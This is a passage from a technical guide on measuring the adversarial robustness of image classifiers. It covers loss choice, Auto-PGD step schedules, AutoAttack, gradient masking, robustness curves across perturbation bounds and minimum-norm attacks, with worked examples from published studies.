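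Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) became the best-known case of a published result that more steps and restarts overturned. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow claimed 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Engstrom and colleagues ran a longer attack on a different ALP model, which reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and got 98.6% of images classified as the randomly chosen wrong class. They also plotted the loss around individual test images and found that ALP sometimes made the surface bumpier, with lower loss close to the image.

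*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) avoided the mismatch between models by running weak and strong attacks on the same networks. One was an ALP network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues trained others using two methods from Kannan's paper that need less computation. Clean logit pairing makes the network's outputs for pairs of unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing keeps the outputs small.

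| Network | Short attack, one start | Long attack, one start | Long attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, at a bound of 16/255, the short attack used 10 steps of 2/255, and the long one used 400 steps of 4/255 and up to 100 starts. On MNIST, at a bound of 0.3, the short attack used 40 steps of 0.01, and the long one used 200 steps of about 0.2 and up to 10,000 starts. In both cases, the short attack's steps also added up to less than the distance from one edge of the bound to the other.

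For single MNIST images, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss from each of 10,000 starts. They looked for losses above 2.30, which is −ln(0.1). Above that value, the model gives the correct digit a probability below 0.1, so it must give at least one of the other nine digits a higher probability. For some images, the attack reached a loss that high only from a good starting point.

The stronger attack cut accuracy by 66 points for logit squeezing, but also by 7 points for adversarial training, so restarts matter even for sound defences. ALP may still have some value. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a network trained with it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for full adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was real robustness or a loss surface on which the attack still missed some adversarial examples.

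### A loss that vanishes or rewards the wrong change

A formula called softmax turns a classifier's class scores, or logits, z into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where y is the correct class. As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient approaches 0, until rounding leaves PGD no sign to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing a single prediction.

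One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Under PGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy plateaued at 78.94% for all three step sizes, with or without momentum. PGD with a margin loss cut its accuracy to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made the attack much more effective.

Cross-entropy can also increase for the wrong change, even when its gradient is large enough to use. It rises whenever the correct class becomes less probable, even if the lost probability spreads over many other classes and none of them becomes the top prediction. The margin loss, max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y, measures misclassification more directly, because it is positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. But it still grows with the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble again. It can also fail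 when one of its two terms dominates the gradient, a problem known as imbalanced gradients.

Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π₁ − z_π₃ )

Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the constant cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. In this example the first of the three logits belongs to the correct class:

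| | Logits 10, 7, 2 | Logits 1,000, 700, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p_y | 0.048 | about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to 0 |
| Margin loss | −3 | −300 |
| DLR loss | −0.375 | −0.375 |

The choice of loss made a substantial difference across the 43 models compared. The best fixed-step attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. But no loss was best on every model. On the overconfident model above, PGD with steps of ε/4 left robust accuracy at 40.28% with the margin loss and 51.99% with DLR. On another model, the margin loss was 21 points worse than DLR even at its best step size.

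*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests a margin loss on probabilities instead of logits, defined as the highest wrong-class probability minus p_y. On 29 highly ranked robust models, it lowered measured accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points compared with the best of the three older losses, with the largest gains on ImageNet. It is a useful addition for models with working gradients, but its gradient also vanishes when p_y rounds to 1, so it can't replace DLR on an overconfident model.

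### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

In Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced with the DLR loss, the user chooses only the number of iterations. The attack takes large steps first to explore, then shortens them when progress slows.

1. Start with a step size η of 2ε.
2. Compute an ordinary PGD step from the current image xₜ to a point z. Then combine it with the previous move: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75(z − xₜ) + 0.25(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ). The last term is momentum.
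3. Store the image with the highest loss so far.
4. Review progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
5. Halve η at a checkpoint if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last one raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
6. After halving η, go back to the stored image and continue from there.

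Momentum damps oscillation. If a pixel value has just moved by +2 and the gradient step alone would move it by −2, it moves by −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The 75% rule detects overshooting: at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for η to stay at 2ε. The other rule detects cycles in which the loss rises for several steps, drops sharply and rises again, so that most steps raise the loss but the best loss never improves. At a bound of 8/255, eight halvings would reduce η from 16/255 to about 0.06/255.

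Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with DLR loss. It lost mainly where the crude step of 2ε worked best. On the interpolation-trained model above, robust accuracy was 69.36% under Auto-PGD and 62.52% under PGD with steps of 2ε.

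Reducing the step size during a run also flattens the loss curve near the end, whether or not the attack has found the maximum. In longer runs of Auto-PGD, the loss rose more slowly but finished higher, so a plateau at the end of a single run is not evidence that the attack has converged.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each the same number of model evaluations. Each attack was scored from 0 to 100 by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack had found. Two versions of Auto-PGD led the l-infinity ranking on CIFAR-10, and no attack that came first in its category used a fixed step size. But the original Auto-PGD code scored 97.5 and the version in the ART library scored 77.5. ART makes five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowed evaluations. On ImageNet the original,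 which uses cross-entropy loss by default, scored 39.1, and the AdvLib library's version, which uses DLR loss, scored 97. The name "Auto-PGD" alone therefore doesn't specify the number of restarts or the loss, which can decide the result.

### AutoAttack and its standing

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, from one start.
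- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three has 100 iterations. The targets matter because an untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong class is currently closest, and that class may be a dead end. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted Auto-PGD with DLR and five restarts left 48.41% accuracy, while nine targeted runs left 35.93%. (The targeted formula uses the fourth-largest logit, so it needs at least four classes.)

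Using a variety of attacks and losses also matters. One network in the 2020 re-evaluation kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% with the targeted DLR loss. Another, whose output jumps abruptly as its input changes, stayed at 79.28% under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack.

The drops in that re-evaluation exceeded 30 points for 8 of the 49 non-randomised models, and one MNIST defence fell from a published 64.25% to zero. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone gave lower accuracy than published for 21 models, and with targeted DLR it did so for 45. Only one model's figure held up, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Croce and Hein also attacked randomised defences in nine settings, and every score fell, seven by more than ten points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack.

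AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits its popularity to fixed settings, a variety of attacks and automatic convergence checks. The last claim is too strong, because Auto-PGD adapts its step size but nothing in AutoAttack tests whether a longer run would find more adversarial examples.

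AutoAttack still gives much lower accuracy than plain PGD on some models. For one training method at the standard bound, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. On well-behaved models, other attacks reduce accuracy only slightly more than AutoAttack does. Xie, Zheng and colleagues combined 17 attacks against ten top-ranked CIFAR-10 models and measured accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack on nine of them, and 0.99 points lower on the other.

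The full evaluation takes 4,900 attack steps by their count, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than the RobustBench figures, a gap small enough to ignore when models differ by five points but not when they differ by half a point.

Opinions differ on how much a good AutoAttack score proves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. These criticisms concern realism more than whether AutoAttack finds the adversarial examples inside the bound. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews nine sources and lists the reliability of fixed attack suites as disputed. By contrast, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean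 and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack scores because Square Attack needs no gradients, but there is a clear counterexample to this claim.

### A front end that hides the gradient

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, a shortcut that carries the input image past its layers to the output, so the image can pass through almost unchanged. They froze the classifier and gave only the front end adversarial training, with a tiny learning rate and at most one pass through the data. These are the results for a ResNet-18 classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images at the standard bound:

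| Attack | Classifier alone | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| Gradient-based parts of AutoAttack | not run | 75% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 1% |
| PGD with BPDA, 10 steps, 5 restarts | not run | 0% |

Ten BPDA steps, with the gradient taken from the classifier alone, broke every image, while 50 steps with the exact gradient broke almost none.

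Every component of the model is differentiable, and designers normally add skip connections to help gradients flow, but a front end that barely changes its input can still make the gradient misleading. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is never more than 0.01 away from x, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), varies between −9 and 11. An attack that follows this slope will often step in the wrong direction, and taking more steps or changing the loss will not correct this.

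Square Attack exposes this model's weakness, so the full AutoAttack, which includes it, would have given the right result. The full AutoAttack gave a misleading result when Boytsov and colleagues used a classifier already adversarially trained at 2/255. It left 41.0% accuracy at the standard bound, but adversarial examples made for the classifier alone and then fed to the complete model reduced accuracy to 15.2%. For a defence that chose at random among three such models for each prediction, a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with Square Attack added, left 90.8% accuracy, while the transferred examples left 18.2%.

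### A grid to try

The settings below cover the failures of step size, starting point and loss. They are a starting point for one defence at one bound.

| Setting | First pass | Second pass, on surviving images |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | ε/10, ε/4, ε, 2ε and Auto-PGD | The best two or three combinations of step size and loss |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, margin and DLR | As above |
| Starts | 1 | 10, then 100 on a sample |
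| Target | None | None, then the nine highest-scoring wrong classes |
| Iterations | 100 | 100, then 200 |

The first pass has 15 combinations. It needs at most 1.5 million gradient computations on 1,000 images, and fewer if each image drops out once an attack succeeds. If 100 starts break images that survived 10 starts, the number of starts needs to go up again.

As with restarts, one successful run is enough to count an image as broken. A randomised defence is an exception because a single wrong answer may be due to chance, so each adversarial example needs retesting on fresh random draws.

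The pattern of results also helps find the fault. If margin or DLR does far better than cross-entropy, the evaluator should count how many gradient entries are exactly zero. If steps of 2ε clearly work best, the loss surface is probably rough and the attack needs many more starts. If all 15 combinations leave robust accuracy close to clean accuracy, the gradient is the most likely cause, and the next attack should replace the gradient, starting with that of any component whose output is nearly the same as its input.

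## Measuring attack success across perturbation bounds

An attack tuned at one bound may be too weak at another, and comparing results across bounds can reveal this. A model's true robust accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed that at 8/255, so if the measured robust accuracy is higher at 16/255, the attack at that bound is too weak. A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the bound, makes such errors visible.

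The curve also describes a defence better than a single score can. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack may do well at one bound and poorly at another. They calculate the attack success rate over all test images, so robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate and equals clean accuracy at ε = 0.

### How to run the sweep

1. Choose the bounds. Start at 0, include the standard bound, and go up until robust accuracy reaches zero. For CIFAR-10, a reasonable first set is 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 255, all divided by 255. Add more bounds wherever the curve drops steeply.
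2. Use the same images at every bound, including those that the model misclassifies before any attack.
3. Scale the attack with the bound. With N steps, a step size of 2.5ε/N lets each pixel value cross the whole allowed range at any bound. Keeping the step size fixed and raising N in proportion to ε also works, but costs more.
4. Attack every image separately at every bound and save the results. These give the raw curve.
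5. Carry successes forward. An image that the attack breaks at 4/255 counts as broken at every larger bound, whatever the later runs found. This gives the combined curve.

Four invented images show what the last step does.

| Image | Run at 4/255 | Run at 8/255 | Run at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | broken | broken | broken |
| B | survives | broken | survives |
| C | survives | survives | broken |
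| D | survives | survives | survives |
| Raw robust accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Combined robust accuracy | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The combined figure of 25% is the right one to report at 16/255, because the adversarial example found for image B at 8/255 is also within 16/255. The raw curve never rises here, even though the attack at 16/255 missed that example. Totals can therefore hide such reversals, so it helps to count them image by image as well.

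### Why the true curve cannot rise

Let B(x, ε) be the set of all valid images within ε of an image x, and take two bounds with ε₁ < ε₂. Every image within ε₁ of x is also within ε₂ of it, so B(x, ε₁) is a subset of B(x, ε₂). If the classifier is right on everything in the larger set, it is right on everything in the smaller one. Every test image that is robust at ε₂ is therefore robust at ε₁ too. Writing ρ*(ε) for true robust accuracy at ε, this gives

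ρ*(ε₂) ≤ ρ*(ε₁)

The proof assumes a deterministic classifier and the same test images at both bounds. It assumes nothing about the network's architecture, training or gradients.

The robust accuracy measured with PGD is the true robust accuracy, ρ*(ε), plus the share of images whose adversarial examples PGD missed. This share can differ from one bound to the next. If true robust accuracy falls by 5 points between two bounds while the share missed grows by 12, measured robust accuracy rises by 7 points.

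The gap can grow because a run at a larger bound starts over with larger steps and may follow a different path from the run at the smaller bound. Suppose a classifier errs only when one pixel value increases by between 2.5 and 3.5 (in units of 1/255), and the loss peaks at 3. PGD starts from the clean image and takes steps of ε/4. With ε = 3, it reaches 3 in four steps. With ε = 16, it jumps to 4, returns to 0, and repeats this until it runs out of steps.

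Attack success need not increase strictly with the bound, although some descriptions of this test ask for that. Success cannot increase after it reaches 100%, and the curve can also be level in the middle if no image has its smallest adversarial perturbation in that range. For example, in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell blank bubbles from filled-in ones on scanned US ballots, and attacked each classifier on 500 images of each kind that it had classified correctly. The robust accuracy of one linear classifier was 50.0% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, 49.9% at 32/255, and zero at 64/255. At 4/255 the attack already caused every blank bubble to be misclassified, but nearly all the filled-in ones were still classified correctly at 32/255. Gradient attacks work very well on linear classifiers, so this plateau is almost certainly real.

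### Keep the raw runs

Carrying successes forward from smaller bounds to larger ones ensures that the combined curve of robust accuracy never rises. This brings the curve closer to the model's true robustness, but it also hides any tendency of the attack to get worse at larger bounds. An evaluator therefore needs the combined curve to score the defence and the raw runs to check the attack.

Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, audited a detector of tampered power-grid measurements that runs on a simulated four-qubit quantum circuit. They ran ten steps of PGD at each of four bounds ε up to 0.15, with a step size of 2.5ε/10. At each bound, they kept the most damaging result from that bound and all smaller ones, a method that also works for images. The combined accuracy of the full model fell from 72.5% with no attack to 6.5% at the largest bound.

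They also saved the separate PGD results for one input from each of 40 model evaluations. In 35 cases the loss never fell as the bound grew, but in the other 5 it did. The combined curves don't show these failures.

One of the audit's four tests for gradient masking checks whether the combined loss ever falls as the bound grows. All 50 cases passed, but this was almost certain because carrying results forward prevents the loss from falling. The test can therefore catch a programming error but not a weak attack. The evidence about the attack comes from the 35 and the 5.

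### A curve with the expected shape

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide a curve to practise on in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples with a bound of 8/255 for the pixels that most influence its output and 7/255 for the rest. Then they attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at several bounds. The last three columns are calculated from their accuracy figures.

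| Bound | Robust accuracy | Success, all images | Success, images right before the attack | Accuracy lost per 1/255 since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.42% | 16.58% | 0% | |
| 8/255 | 43.65% | 56.35% | 47.7% | 4.97 points |
| 16/255 | 10.70% | 89.30% | 87.2% | 4.12 points |
| 32/255 | 0.49% | 99.51% | 99.4% | 0.64 points |
| 64/255 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.02 points |

Robust accuracy falls with each increase in the perturbation bound and reaches zero. The fall slows after 16/255 because few correctly classified images are left to break. Linear interpolation between 8/255 and 16/255 suggests that the attack breaks half of the images that were originally classified correctly at a bound of about 8.5/255.

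Zhang and colleagues trained with steps of 2/255 but don't give a separate step size for this sweep. If they used the same one, 20 steps were too few to reach the edge of the 64/255 bound. The zero in the last row would still hold, because too short an attack can only overstate robust accuracy, and the true figure can't be below zero. The 0.49% at 32/255 could be too high.

The curve's smoothness does not show that its values are accurate, because an attack that misses a similar share of images at neighbouring bounds still produces a smooth curve. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured 42.93% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 41.74% under AutoAttack. The curve's value of 43.65% is therefore at least 1.9 points too high, which is about 190 of the 10,000 test images.

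### A curve that goes wrong

The ballot classifiers had no defence against adversarial examples, yet some of their curves were badly wrong. Mahmood and colleagues attacked them using Auto-PGD with two losses, cross-entropy and a modified DLR loss. The table gives robust accuracy for three networks. "Mixed" training data included artificial marks that are hard to classify, and "clear" data contained only blank and properly filled bubbles.

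| Network, training data and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, mixed, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, mixed, modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, mixed, modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
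| ResNet-20, clear, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear, modified DLR | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, the first ResNet-20 appears almost four times as robust at 16/255 as at 4/255, which is impossible. The VGG-16 curve falls to zero and then rises to 45.3% at the largest bound. Carrying successes forward from smaller bounds would change that 45.3% to zero and make the curve look normal, even though the attack failed on almost half the images at the largest bound.

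A flat curve can be just as wrong. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy gave the first ResNet-20 a robust accuracy of 16.6% at every bound from 4/255 to 255/255. The curve passes the monotonicity test because accuracy never rises, but the modified loss shows that the true value is 0% throughout.

To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD at a bound of 0.031 and checked at each step whether the whole gradient was exactly zero. It was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubble images on the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, and for 179 of 1,000 on the one trained on mixed data. PGD cannot move such an image from its starting point at any bound, which probably explains the flat 16.6%. The rise under Auto-PGD may come from its opening step of 2ε. At a large bound, this step moves the image far, possibly to a region where the network is again completely confident and the gradient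 is zero.

The zeros come from rounding. Mahmood and colleagues worked through the calculation for two similar-looking images, both labelled as marked:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "marked" | 49.218 | 18.516 |
| Logit for "blank" | −48.582 | −18.059 |
| Probability of "blank" | 3 × 10⁻⁴³, rounded to 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gradient of cross-entropy | exactly zero | tiny but not zero |

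The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. For image A, the computer calculates (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation, which computes the gradient layer by layer from the output to the input, then multiplies everything by zero. For image B, the second entry is only 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but PGD needs only its sign.

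Ordinary 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. A two-class network gives its less likely class a probability that small when its logits differ by about 87, and image A's logits differ by 98. PyTorch, which ran the networks, can reduce precision further by using a less precise number format for some calculations on NVIDIA chips. Mahmood and colleagues did not test 64-bit numbers, which can represent far smaller probabilities.

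The DLR loss needs a third logit, but a ballot classifier has only two, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the margin loss. Its gradient with respect to the logits is −1 for the correct class and +1 for the other, however confident the network is. With this loss, none of the twelve accuracy curves (six kinds of classifier, each trained on two datasets) rose as the bound increased, and all of them reached zero by 255/255. Cross-entropy did slightly better on VGG-16 at two bounds, so the final score should still combine the results of both losses.

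Accuracy can also rise with the perturbation bound because the attack and the evaluation use different models. Mahmood and colleagues printed perturbed blank bubbles, scanned them, and passed the scans through a denoiser before classifying them. ResNet-20 classified 96.2% of these images correctly at 16/255 and 99.6% at 32/255. The attack had computed the perturbations for the classifier alone, without the printer, scanner or denoiser. The proof does not cover this result because it applies to the best perturbation for the complete system.

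When a raw curve rises, the images to examine are those that broke at a smaller bound and survived at a larger one. These checks cover the causes above:

- Confirm that the attack computes its gradient on the same model, with the same preprocessing, as the evaluation.
- Count the images whose gradient is exactly zero at the first step.
- Switch from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss.
- Repeat the run at the larger bound with the step size from the smaller one. If this breaks the images again, the larger steps were probably overshooting.

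### Getting the whole curve from one attack

PGD looks for any adversarial example within a fixed bound. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with x + δ a valid image

Here f(x + δ) is the predicted class and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. If d(x) is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack finds, the robustness curve for n images is

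ρ(ε) = (1/n) × (number of images with d(x) > ε)

Suppose the nearest adversarial examples found for five images are at distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. The model misclassifies the first image without any attack, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255, 20% at 16/255 and zero from 20/255 onwards. The area under this curve is 7.6/255, which is the average of the five distances, and the same relationship holds for any robustness curve.

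In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) converted Auto-PGD into an attack of this kind. The attack first estimates the distance to the nearest wrong answer by treating the network as linear. For the l-infinity norm, this estimate is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient. A margin of 2.4 and a sum of 100 would give 0.024, or about 6/255. The attack then shrinks its bound towards the size of the best perturbation so far after each success, and expands it after each failure. The step size changes in proportion to the bound. At checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example.

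The distance found is never smaller than the true minimum, so the resulting curve is never below the true one. The curve also never rises, because an image with d(x) = 5/255 counts as broken at every larger bound. As with carried-forward successes, this removes a warning sign, since a rise would have shown that the attack was failing. An evaluator who uses a minimum-norm attack should also run ordinary PGD separately at a few bounds.

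AttackBench bases its scores for attacks on these curves. It takes the smallest perturbation that any attack in its pool found for each image, and draws the curve that those perturbations give. An attack's score is then:

score = (C − A) / (C − A_best)

A is the area under the attack's curve, A_best is the area under the best curve, and C is clean accuracy multiplied by the bound at which the best curve reaches zero. If clean accuracy is 80% and the best curve reaches zero at 40/255, C is 32 (in units of 1/255). If A is 13 and A_best is 10 in the same units, the score is (32 − 13)/(32 − 10) = 19/22, or 86%.

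Cinà and colleagues report that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the AdvLib library's code but 26% with the ART library's. They don't say which norm this is for, but the gap is much larger than the 20-point gap between the original code and ART under the l-infinity norm. The score is also relative to the pool of attacks, so a poor attack can score 100% if every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial examples.

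### How rankings change with the bound

Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks to compare 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 of the models to choose combinations of attacks, then tested those combinations on the other 13. Their largest combination allows 12,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

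Over the whole l-infinity curve, this combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 held-out models. At the standard bound it did so on only 5, and the robust accuracy it measured was on average 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack therefore remains the better choice for a single l-infinity score. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks all need gradients and so don't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

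Model rankings under AutoAttack changed a lot with the perturbation bound. On CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places across the bounds tested. On ImageNet under the l-infinity norm, all ten models moved by at least two places.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank models without choosing a bound. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance among the compared models. These distances define the curve of an imaginary best model. A real model's index is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the imaginary model's curve. The table compares the index with AutoAttack's result at the usual ImageNet bound for five models, named after their designers.

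| ImageNet model | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez-Muñoz | 53.9% | 75.0 |
| Singh, first model | 53.8% | 83.9 |
| Singh, second model | 53.0% | 82.0 |
| Singh, third model | 51.3% | 79.5 |
| Chen | 45.2% | 74.1 |

The Rodríguez-Muñoz model has the highest accuracy of the ten at 4/255, by one image, but it comes fourth on the index. Its lead over the Chen model shrinks from 8.7 points of accuracy to 0.9 points on the index. These two models swap order beyond 4/255, and Scionis and colleagues say this is the only such l-infinity crossing they observed, but the table suggests there are others. The third Singh model is 2.6 points behind the Rodríguez-Muñoz model at 4/255 yet has a larger area under its curve, so it must be ahead at other bounds, probably larger ones.

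The ranking also changes on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, two models tie for first with 67.8% and a third has 66.5%. On the index, the third model ranks first with 87.7, while the other two have 83.8 and 83.7.

The index gives every bound equal weight, which removes the need to choose one. But this means a few images that survive very large perturbations can make up for many that fail just above the standard bound. High clean accuracy also raises the index, because it lifts the start of the curve. Someone who has to defend against perturbations of up to 8/255 should still rank models by their accuracy at 8/255.

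### Slopes and crossings

The slope of the true curve at a given bound shows how many images have their nearest adversarial example at about that distance. In the curve from Zhang and colleagues, robust accuracy falls by 33 points between 8/255 and 16/255, so the attack first succeeds on about a third of all test images in that range. Adversarial training aims at robustness only up to the training bound, so a steep fall just above it doesn't mean the defence is broken. For instance, Durgule's network trained at ε = 0.1 lost most of its robust accuracy when the attack bound doubled.

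A gentle slope is harder to interpret, because it could mean that robustness extends to larger perturbations or that the attack gets weaker as the bound grows. The ballot network's curve was flat at 16.6%, yet the network had no robustness at those bounds. An evaluator should repeat the tests of iterations, step size and loss at the larger bounds before attributing a gentle slope to the defence.

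If two curves cross, the better defence depends on the bound, and neither defence is necessarily broken. The crossing could be an artefact, because each measured curve is an upper limit on the true one and the attack may be weaker against one of the models. Running a stronger attack on both models, at bounds on either side of the crossing, can test this.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one. If an attack that uses little computation already puts the new defence's curve below the established defence's curve from the full attack, they reject the new defence without running the full attack on it. More computation on the new defence can only lower its curve, so it can't reverse the order. But the established defence's true curve may be lower still, especially if that defence masks its gradients, so the shortcut is safe only if the attack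 on the established defence was strong.

Comparisons also depend on the units of the horizontal axis. The detector that Friedewald and colleagues studied can include a module that shrinks its inputs. They divided the area under each curve by the range of bounds tested, which gives the average accuracy over that range. With the same limits on changes to the raw measurements, this average was 0.395 with the module and 0.359 without it. They then lowered the limits for the version without the module to compensate for its greater sensitivity, and its average rose to 0.539. The ranking reversed because that version now faced raw changes of at most 0.059 instead of 0.15.

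In the threat model for image classifiers, ε limits changes to the original pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A common mistake is to apply this limit after preprocessing. If a program divides pixel values by 0.25 and then applies a bound of 32/255, the attack can change the original pixels by only 8/255. The curve stretches to four times its proper width, and the defence appears as robust at 32/255 as it really is at 8/255.

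## Why success must approach 100% at very large bounds

As the perturbation bound grows, robust accuracy can't rise and must eventually fall. At a large enough bound, nearly every test image has an adversarial example, whatever the defence, and the evaluator can construct it without running an attack. The evaluator can therefore check PGD against a known answer with two extra runs, at bounds of 128/255 and 255/255. On a dataset with ten equally large classes, robust accuracy should be at most 10% at 128/255 and zero at 255/255. The proofs assume a deterministic classifier that always picks one of its classes.

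### One grey image for the whole test set

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every test image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image some label, say "frog", so grey is an adversarial example for every test image that isn't a frog. The classifier can be right only on the frogs, which make up 10% of a balanced ten-class test set.

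A classifier that labels every image "frog" keeps exactly 10% accuracy, so this limit cannot be lowered. If the classes differ in size, the limit is the share of the largest one. In the MNIST test set that is the digit 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, or 11.35%. An 8-bit image has no value of exactly 0.5. Its middle greys, 127 and 128, are up to 128 steps from an extreme, so the run uses a bound of 128/255.

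At this bound, at most 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can remain correctly classified under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues classified 8,714 correctly before the attack, so PGD must succeed on at least 90% of all images, or 88.5% of those 8,714.

At ε = 1, the attacker can change any valid image into any other. Robust accuracy is therefore zero unless the classifier gives every possible input the same label. If it gives at least two labels, at least one is wrong for any given test image, and the attacker can substitute an image that receives that label. Two images are enough to attack a whole test set. For example, the attacker can replace every test image that isn't a cat with an image classified as a cat, and replace the cats with an image classified as a ship.

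Distances under the l2 norm are also limited, though the numbers are larger. A 32-by-32 colour image is at most 0.5 × √3,072 = 27.7 from a uniform mid-grey image, and at most 55.4 from any other image. Carlini and colleagues give a tighter figure for MNIST, where the median l2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9.

### Two images and their midpoint

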